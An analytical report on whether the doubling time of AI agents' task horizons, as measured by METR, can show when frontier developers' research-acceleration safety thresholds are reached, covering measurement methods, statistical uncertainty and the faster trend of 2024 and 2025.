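# Task-Horizon Doubling Time as a Measure for AI Research Acceleration Thresholds

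## Task horizons, doubling times and research-acceleration thresholds

An AI agent's task horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs for them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models' capabilities and risks, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had grown exponentially since 2019. It estimated the doubling time at about seven months, or about four months for the more recent models.

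The leading AI developers have adopted thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research, and have said they will reassess risk or add safeguards when those thresholds are reached. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, models should improve faster and the doubling time of their task horizons should shrink, so a regulator could track the doubling time to see a threshold approaching. How well this works depends first on what a task horizon is.

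### What a task horizon measures

An AI agent's 50% task horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. For example, an agent that completed nearly all ten-minute tasks, about half of one-hour tasks and almost no four-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of about one hour.

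METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, expressed as the time humans take to do them. Many people mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone. The agent's own speed doesn't affect the horizon. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. Working through many short tasks in a row doesn't lengthen the horizon either. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because they could be split among a thousand people. METR reserves long human times for work whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complicated system where each fix exposes the next fault.

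The 50% success rate used to define a model's horizon can reflect both differences between tasks and inconsistent results on the same task. When METR gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For work that has to be dependable, METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. GPT-5's is 26 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

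METR's human times come mostly from contractors who are skilled but new to the task. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a freelancer or new hire two hours, and someone who already knows the project would often need less time. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. "AI can now do two-hour tasks" is close to meaningless without the name of the task suite, the fixed set of timed tasks used to measure the horizon. Doubling times are less affected by this problem, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged.

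### The arithmetic of doubling

If H₀ is the horizon at the start and T is the doubling time, the horizon after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Suppose an agent starts with a horizon of 1 hour. If the doubling time T is 7 months, the horizon doubles about 1.7 times (12/7) in a year and reaches 3.3 hours. If T is 4 months, it doubles three times and reaches 8 hours. After two years, the horizon is 10.8 hours in the first case and 64 hours in the second.

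METR obtains T by plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the release date of each leading model and fitting a straight line. Taking logarithms to base 2, the formula becomes

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/T

so the slope of the line is 1/T, the number of doublings per month. Halving T doubles the slope. This gives a simple definition of the acceleration ratio, the current rate of progress divided by the rate in some reference period: for horizons, it is the old doubling time divided by the new one. A fall from seven months to four is a ratio of 7/4, or 1.75. A ratio of 2 would take a fall to three and a half months.

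Doubling the rate squares the growth over any given period, so a year's growth rises from 3.3-fold at T = 7 to 10.8-fold at T = 3.5. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, applies the same arithmetic to effective scale, where a normal year brings a ninefold gain and a year at double the rate brings roughly an 81-fold gain.

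All of this assumes exponential growth, which is an empirical question. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. If research accelerated, the line on the logarithmic chart would bend, and it takes more data to establish a bend than a slope.

### Why developers set thresholds for research speed

Most thresholds in developers' safety policies concern a particular dangerous ability, such as help with making biological weapons. The danger in fast AI research is less direct. Anthropic singles it out because it could speed up capabilities so much that all the other threats develop very quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the related reason that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than current oversight can identify and contain them, including risks to human control of the AI system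 itself. Google also worries that someone could steal a model that can speed up AI research and use it to build even more powerful ones.

The three companies word their thresholds differently:

- Anthropic, in version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, plausibly owing in large part to the automation of research.
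- OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement is either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generational improvement, such as that from its model o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.
- Google DeepMind's "acceleration level 1", in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies when Google has used a model to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result.

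OpenAI's current text dates from April 2025, and the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it will revise the framework. The current version commits OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The "High" threshold comes before Critical and is met by a model that would help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant. This threshold is meant to make OpenAI start slow investments in security and safety research before it needs them. Google recommends stronger protection of the model's weights at acceleration level 1, and requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before outside release or high-risk internal use.

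Each of these speed clauses concerns the pace of progress, not something a model can do in a test, and that pace is undefined until someone chooses a measure of progress. The pace of progress also differs from the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's earlier wording left open which of the two had to double, and in April Anthropic (2026) settled on progress in aggregate capabilities. The difference is large because researchers are only one input to progress. If they work twice as fast with the same number of chips, progress will probably less than double. METR's threshold is based on researchers instead. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, compared with researchers who have no AI help, as a precursor of AI takeover.

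Taking the horizon as the measure of progress, the acceleration ratios translate into doubling times as follows.

| Acceleration ratio | Doubling time, if the reference is 7 months | Doubling time, if the reference is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 1.4 months (six weeks) | 0.8 months (24 days) |
| 10 | 0.7 months (three weeks) | 0.4 months (12 days) |

Anthropic's twofold threshold belongs in the top row and OpenAI's fivefold threshold in the middle row. METR's tenfold threshold does not belong in the bottom row because it refers to speeding up researchers, which would speed up progress by a smaller, unknown factor.

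Such a table is appealing partly because outsiders can fill it in. Developers mostly judge their own thresholds. Google plans to draw on information about its own acceleration, and the essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only tracked risk without an external evaluator when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Outsiders who are given access may be unable to show their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found informative. But METR can measure the horizons of public models without a developer's internal records, and anyone can check the fit.

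### Four tests for a measure of progress

Even a public measure is useless if it is the wrong one for a research-acceleration threshold. A suitable measure has to pass four tests.

For doubling time to be a sound measure, each doubling of the horizon must represent the same amount of progress, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. It is far from obvious that this holds. If long tasks require few skills that medium-length tasks do not, later doublings will be easier than earlier ones, and the doubling time T will shrink even if research does not speed up. Conversely, a skill that matters only in week-long projects could slow the horizon's growth just as research accelerates.

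The reference rate must be stable, because the choice of reference can determine whether an acceleration threshold is met. A new doubling time of three and a half months gives a ratio of 2 against the seven-month trend, which exactly meets a twofold threshold, but only 1.14 against the four-month trend. OpenAI ties its reference to 2024, and Anthropic ties its own to a period without significant AI contributions to research. Google's "historical rates" could refer to almost any period.

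The measure must change when research speeds up, and not for other reasons. Horizons could grow faster because a company bought more chips or hired more people, or because developers trained their models on tasks that resemble the test suite. Anthropic guards against some of this by requiring that the automation of research be a plausible cause, but a doubling time measures only how fast horizons grow, whatever the cause. Research could also speed up without changing the doubling time, if the gains went into making models cheaper or better at work outside the suite.

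Finally, the measure must be available in time to act on it. OpenAI rightly calls its one-fifth criterion a lagging indicator. By the time it applies, progress has already run at five times the 2024 pace for three months, which equals fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace. Doubling times lag as well, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model and publishes results only once the model is public. A single result is also weak evidence of the current doubling time. The horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, was compatible with both the seven-month and the four-month trend.

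The faster task horizons grow, the sooner they outgrow the tasks used to measure them. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it introduced that January. A horizon of 1 hour reaches 16 hours after four doublings, which take 28 months at T = 7 months. At the 24-day doubling time that OpenAI's threshold would imply against the four-month trend, they take a little over three months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they grew.

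Recognising a threshold too late is already a practical problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold at the time. Five days later, Anthropic filed an amendment to its prospectus saying it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Such an early judgement needs a trend that can be extrapolated with some confidence, and METR tried to supply one with its first doubling time.

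## The first measurement: METR's seven-month doubling time (March 2025)

The seven-month figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a METR study of 13 AI models and 170 tasks. Every step, from timing people to fitting the trend, involved choices that could have raised or lowered the measured horizons. Far fewer could have changed the doubling time, but those matter most for a research-acceleration threshold.

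### Timing people on 170 tasks

METR's first task suite, TH1, combined three sets of tasks:

- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each meant to take an expert eight hours.
- Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) supplied 66 single steps of 1 to 30 seconds. METR wrote these for the study because the oldest models could do nothing longer.

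One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script among four files, takes three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every attempt. For tasks with graded scores, the researchers set a threshold for success.

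METR hired contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other testers' times. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which would badly distort the timing of a two-second task. The study used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

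A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. If one tester needs 30 minutes and another two hours, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 75. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicted the models' success better. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put the effect of this choice at about 25%. On RE-Bench, where everyone had eight hours, success instead means matching the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. METR's staff estimated the length of tasks that nobody had completed successfully.

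Leaving out failed attempts is harder to defend. The people who succeed at a task also tend to be the fast ones, so dropping the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. The argument for dropping them is that many testers failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged them to abandon hard tasks early. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the testers, it gave a human horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They concluded that they might be underestimating the length of the longest tasks, and with it the pace of AI progress.

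### From success rates to a horizon

Each AI model worked through a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, returns the results and repeats until the model submits an answer or exhausts its budget. Models often pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so METR ran each of them about eight times per task. It then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

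Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The fit gives h and β for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The method comes from exam research, where statisticians estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together. Kwa and colleagues instead fixed each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of human time, and estimated only the models' ability.

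Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds in 77% of runs on 15-minute tasks and 23% of runs on four-hour tasks. The logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The log-odds are ln(0.77/0.23) = 1.2 at 15 minutes and −1.2 at four hours. Four hours is four doublings above 15 minutes, so the log-odds fall by 2.4/4 = 0.6 per doubling, which is β. They reach zero two doublings above 15 minutes, so the 50% horizon is one hour. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39, which is 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings below one hour, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. At eight hours, three doublings above the 50% horizon, the model should succeed about 14% of the time.

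METR fits the curve by choosing the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. HCAST and SWAA group similar tasks into families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of nine therefore counts as three tasks.

The earliest model, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), had a horizon of about two seconds. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), had a horizon of 59 minutes, which the study's abstract gives as "around 50 minutes". Its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes the progress mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, stronger reasoning and better tool use.

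The 80% horizon is a weak check on the 50% horizon, because both are calculated from the same two numbers. One consequence is that better results on short tasks can lower the 50% horizon, as METR (2026) showed in a March analysis of its modelling assumptions. When it changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6, a much later model, on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and stretched it towards long tasks, so removing them made it steeper. Opus 4.6 was the only model with a substantial drop, because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, where there are few tasks to constrain the curve. In the same month METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons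 by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

### Fitting the line

Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the models' time horizons and found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days, or roughly five and a half to eight months. The first and last points alone give nearly the same doubling time. The horizon grew from two seconds to 59 minutes in six years, a factor of about 1,770, or 10.8 doublings, which works out to one every 6.7 months.

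The confidence interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates how much the result depends on which tasks METR happened to include. METR randomly samples task families, allowing repeats, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It recalculates the horizons, refits the line, and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the results.

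That interval is wide for a research-acceleration threshold. A doubling time of 106 days would mean progress twice as fast as the central estimate, but given the uncertainty about the old trend alone, the twofold mark could be anywhere from about 86 to 125 days. The new trend would also be uncertain, and it would be estimated from less data. Some of the error would cancel if METR measured both trends on the same tasks, since a task that is unusually easy for one model is often easy for others.

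METR judged the uncertainty to be greater than the bootstrap interval implied. In its announcement of the study, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR was fairly confident of "around 1-4 doublings per year", which means a doubling time of 3 to 12 months. This fourfold range was precise enough for METR's purpose of forecasting roughly when AI would handle much longer tasks, but detecting a twofold change in speed requires much more precision.

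METR also chose to fit an exponential, which is a straight line on a log scale. With only two parameters, it explained at least 96% of the variation in the log horizons. A straight line in minutes fits badly. Drawn from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would rise by about ten minutes a year and put GPT-3, from 2020, above ten minutes, but METR needed tasks lasting seconds to measure GPT-3 at all. A hyperbola, which climbs to infinity at a fixed date, fits badly too. Kwa and colleagues considered more flexible curves, including a double exponential, whose growth rate increases over time, and an S-curve, which eventually levels off, but judged that with so few models such curves would probably fit noise. An S-curve looks exponential in its early part, so without signs of a slowdown the data couldn't show where it would flatten.

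Fitting a straight line was a reasonable way to estimate an average rate. Because a straight line has the same slope everywhere, the seven-month figure describes the average pace from 2019 to 2025 but can't show whether that pace was changing. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of faster growth in 2024 and recommended a formal test for a change of slope if the faster growth continued.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

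The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons used to calculate it, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they double. Even if every horizon were off by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, the forecast date for a given horizon would shift by only about two years.

Random errors in the human times also have little effect on the doubling time, even though they are large. In its March analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026), an outside analyst, carried this kind of uncertainty through to the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would change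 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Errors that grow or shrink with task length, however, change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of such errors, which is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers. METR reports another, raised by its colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have estimated lengths instead of timed ones, so consistently misjudging long tasks could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025. METR expects the effect on the long-run trend to be small because its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. But a threshold depends on the most recent part of the trend line, where the estimated lengths matter most.

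The short end of the scale has its own weaknesses. METR regards the SWAA tasks as lower in quality than some existing benchmarks, and few tasks in the suite take between about 15 seconds and four minutes. METR argues that this hardly matters, because the slope would be similar whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or three seconds. Calculated from the first and last models alone, the doubling time would be 5.6 months with the half-second horizon and 7.1 months with the three-second one, so GPT-2 alone can noticeably change that estimate. A line fitted to all the models should change less. The longer tasks provide better evidence for METR's position. Using only those tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that growth from 2023 to 2025 matched the full six-year rate to within 11%.

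Evidence also suggests that some doublings of the horizon are easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere its rise was close to linear in the logarithm. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Even at a steady rate of progress, the doubling time would shorten while models crossed the easier range.

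### Why tasks look longer to outsiders

METR's testers lost time because each task was new to them. Its researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and saw that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

To see how much familiarity matters, Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. For example, the maintainers fixed one fault in 5 minutes, and a contractor took 81. Three AI models also attempted the issues. Their time horizons roughly predicted their results when task length was based on the contractors' times, but predicted them poorly when it was based on the maintainers' times. One of the maintainers' easiest jobs, adding simple comments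 to ten files, took them less than five minutes, but the models never fully succeeded at it in about 30 runs.

If that ratio held generally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon would correspond to between 3 and 12 minutes of an insider's work. The sample is far too small to establish a conversion rate, but the ratio is still relevant to research acceleration because the researchers whom AI would have to speed up or replace at a leading developer are insiders.

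The gap between insiders and outsiders probably varies with task length, so it can distort the doubling time too. Outsiders need time to get to know a project however small the job is, which lengthens short tasks by a larger factor than long ones. Kwa and colleagues encountered this problem when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real software fixes, and found a doubling time of less than three months. The benchmark's task lengths are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. METR timed its own testers on six of the tasks. Tasks in the shortest category took them about 33 minutes, compared with the roughly 4 minutes implied by the benchmark's time ranges. Tasks in the one-to-four-hour category took about 132 minutes, compared with an implied 120. The difference between the two categories is therefore about five doublings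 on the benchmark's scale and two on the testers' scale, so the same improvement in AI would give a much shorter doubling time on the benchmark's scale.

Neither scale is correct for every purpose. An outsider's time indicates what work a company could hand to a new contractor, while an insider's time is closer to what a research team would save. A threshold that specified a doubling time without saying whether the human times came from outsiders or insiders would be ambiguous by more than a factor of two.

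### Messier tasks and uneven abilities

All 170 tasks are tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize a single mistake. METR had two contractors and a researcher rate the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors to find out whether this tidiness inflated the models' results. The factors included whether a task uses up a limited resource, takes place in a changing environment, or gives no way to check an answer before submitting it.

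Among tasks of equal length, the models did worse on the messier ones. But their success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without lengthening the doubling time. The evidence is moderately good at best, because even the messier tasks were benchmark tasks with little of the disorder of a real job. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also scored zero on all the messier tasks, so the trend on those tasks covers only later models. And the researchers chose messiness factors that they already suspected were hard for current AI.

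Making a task messier can slow people down but help a model. In one HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in a folder of documents. METR made a messier version with meaningless file names and a vaguer question, and the average human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%, even though the time-horizon measure treats tasks that take people longer as harder for models. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, didn't find it and guessed. Given the vaguer question, it searched more widely.

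Human time captures only part of what makes a task hard for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI still fails at some things people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, and quickly does others that would take people an extremely long time. In the METR study, Kwa and colleagues removed the part of each model's results that human time predicted, and what remained still correlated between models, at 0.38 on average, because some property other than length was making the same tasks hard for many models.

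A single horizon conceals this unevenness. Tasks near GPT-5's horizon split evenly into those it always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four hours, and that the logistic curve smoothed this sharp drop into a gradual decline with its midpoint at 59 minutes. The critique also objects to drawing large conclusions about AI's future from just 14 tasks. This is a fair objection to treating any one horizon as exact, but it has less force against the six-year trend, which depends on the whole range of tasks from seconds to hours.

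The first study's largest restriction was that it covered only software and research tasks, which METR called an important limitation in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR's follow-up work found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

### What METR extrapolated

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one month, which they counted as 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the context that the study's tasks leave out. Going from 59 minutes to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or 4.3 years at 212 days each, which puts the one-month horizon in mid-2029. The study's 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete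 Long Software Tasks* (2025), presented at NeurIPS, gives a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and keeps the seven-month doubling time.

The interval covers only measurement error. Kwa and colleagues calculated it assuming that the trend continues and that results on the test tasks carry over to real work, and they attributed most of their actual uncertainty to those two assumptions. They expected automation of AI research to speed up the trend and limits on the growth of computing power to slow it down.

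In the first study, Kwa and colleagues said that faster research could shorten the doubling time, but they didn't propose inferring the speed of research from the doubling time or name a doubling time at which research would count as twice as fast. METR warned in its January note that a doubled horizon doesn't mean twice as much automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will then take a person longer to fix. To convert horizons into a research speed-up, METR would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and coding by hand on tasks of different lengths. It would need logs from programming tools or screen recordings, which a chart of horizons doesn't include.

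## The faster trend of 2024 and 2025, and what could explain it

The seven-month doubling time is an average over six years, and the newest models in the first study lay above the long-run trend line. When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024, they found a doubling time of 104 days, or about three and a half months. The long-run doubling time is 212 days, so the acceleration ratio is 2.04. A twofold threshold based on task horizons would have been met in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of one hour.

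Six models are weak evidence for such a conclusion, and the speed-up may have been smaller than it looked. Under a threshold like Anthropic's, even a real doubling of the pace would count only if research automation had plausibly caused a large part of it.

### Three figures for the same year

Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend. They had only six models from 2024 and early 2025, and they found the gap between the two trends hard to distinguish from noise, although it persisted when they changed the scoring method. In their earlier exploratory work on the longer tasks, the doubling time was about six months for models from 2023 and 2024 together, but about three months for the 2024 models alone. This instability was one reason METR used the SWAA tasks to extend the trend back to 2019.

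The revised paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives a doubling time of 143 days for the 2024 models and 207 days for the long run. This lowers the acceleration ratio from 2.04 to 1.45, which would no longer meet a twofold threshold. The paper also reports that OpenAI's o3 lay above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, so chance alone would rarely put a model that far above the line. This is decent evidence that o3 was ahead of the trend, but it is little help in judging whether the slope had changed, because a single jump would produce the same result.

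Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gives a third figure for 2024 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). It estimates that the doubling time was roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August, so progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate.

The horizons of individual models show how estimates of the doubling time for one year can range from 104 to 185 days. The horizons up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from METR's first study. Those of o3 and GPT-5 are also METR results, which tdo (2025) listed together in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. The last column gives the days between each model's release and GPT-5's, divided by the number of doublings between their horizons.

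| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time from this model to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes | 160 days |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.4 minutes | 118 days |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 116 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes | 142 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 29 minutes | 129 days |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 136 days |
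| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 135 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 197 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | |

The doubling time is 116 days if the trend starts at GPT-4o, 142 days if it starts five weeks later at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 197 days if it starts at o3. The last figure is close to the old trend's 212 days. Relative to the old trend, the acceleration ratio ranges from 1.08 to 1.83, depending only on the starting model.

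Fitting a line through several models still leaves the estimate sensitive to which models are included. A line through the five models in the table from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a doubling time of 118 days. Without GPT-4o, it is 146 days.

The start date probably also explains most of the disagreement about 2024. The best horizon barely moved between November 2023 and May 2024. The doubling time is 180 days from the November version of GPT-4 to o1, which includes that period, and 98 days from GPT-4o to o1, which excludes it. The first figure is close to Redwood's 185 days and the second to METR's 104. A regulator looking at the same models would therefore conclude that progress sped up in 2025 if the doubling time for 2024 was 185 days, but that it slowed down if it was 104.

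The growth attributed to 2025 also depends on the date used for o3. Redwood counted it in 2025 because OpenAI released it that April, but OpenAI had previewed a version in December 2024. Using the preview date would move much of that growth into 2024.

Anyone who chooses the start date after looking at the chart will tend to place it where the line begins to steepen, and will then find a faster trend even if the steepening is only random noise. A threshold based on doubling times would need a fixed time window, chosen in advance.

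More data has made the faster trend more credible but has not made the current rate much clearer. METR's January 2026 task suite gave a doubling time of 131 days for recent models, but that same month the forecaster Ajeya Cotra thought it was unclear whether the recent pace was faster than the long-run one. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best model then was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours.

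Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. This implies a doubling time of two months, more than three times as fast as the long-run average. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5, and the upper end would mean a doubling every three weeks.

### Errors in the human times

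Errors in the human times are unlikely to have produced the faster trend. In ErnestScribbler's robustness check, they changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Ten per cent of 212 days is about 21 days, while the gap between METR's two trends was 108 days. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by only 14%.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger testers were given the harder tasks. If they were, the speed-up would probably look too small. Strong testers finish sooner, so long tasks would seem shorter than if the same people had timed the whole suite, and the measured horizons of recent models would be too low. For example, if strong testers took half as long as ordinary ones on all tasks over an hour, using ordinary testers' times would raise GPT-5's horizon to about four and a half hours and cut the doubling time since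 GPT-4o from 116 days to 92.

The check covers only human times. It doesn't address which models to include in the fit, and that choice changes the recent doubling time by far more than 10%.

### New training methods

Kwa and colleagues suggested that developers had found a better way to train agents. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining. They then train it further, increasingly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a multi-step task, a program checks the result, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. METR's tasks are also self-contained and scored by a program, so this kind of training should improve results on them more than on messier work.

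Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1 according to what had gone wrong. As one would expect, fewer of o1's failures came from repeating an action that didn't work (2, compared with 12 for GPT-4). Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. The two samples aren't fully comparable, because o1's failures were on harder tasks.

o3's results point the same way. The revised METR paper gives its average success rate on RE-Bench, the seven eight-hour research problems, as 40%, against 7% for o1 and 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the HCAST tasks, o3 improved much less, to 65% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 58%. The RE-Bench problems ask an agent to improve a number, such as a program's running time or a model's error, and such numbers make convenient rewards for reinforcement learning. A gain concentrated in seven of the longest tasks is also a weak basis for a claim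 about progress in general.

The release dates fit reinforcement learning as an explanation fairly well. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained this way to reason at length, in September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits less well because it came out in June and already had twice GPT-4o's horizon. Anthropic may have used similar methods on it, but the horizon measurements can't show whether it did.

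Models such as o1 and o3 also use more computing power while they work on a task, so part of the gain may come from spending more on each attempt. There was plenty of room to spend more, since more than 80% of the successful attempts in METR's first study cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged.

If reinforcement learning explains the speed-up, it is unclear how long the faster growth will last. Kwa and colleagues thought this training could keep horizons growing faster than before, because it may use computing power more efficiently than pretraining does. They also allowed that the easy gains might be a one-time boost, after which growth would slow again. On balance, they expected training for agency to raise the growth rate.

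Redwood Research leaned towards a temporary gain as the explanation. It found the 2025 data consistent with a one-off jump at o3, followed by growth near the historical rate. The table fits this description, with a doubling time of 80 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 and 197 days from o3 to GPT-5. But these figures depend heavily on o3's exact horizon. If it is about 110 minutes, as in the revised METR paper, instead of 92, the doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 would be 357 days.

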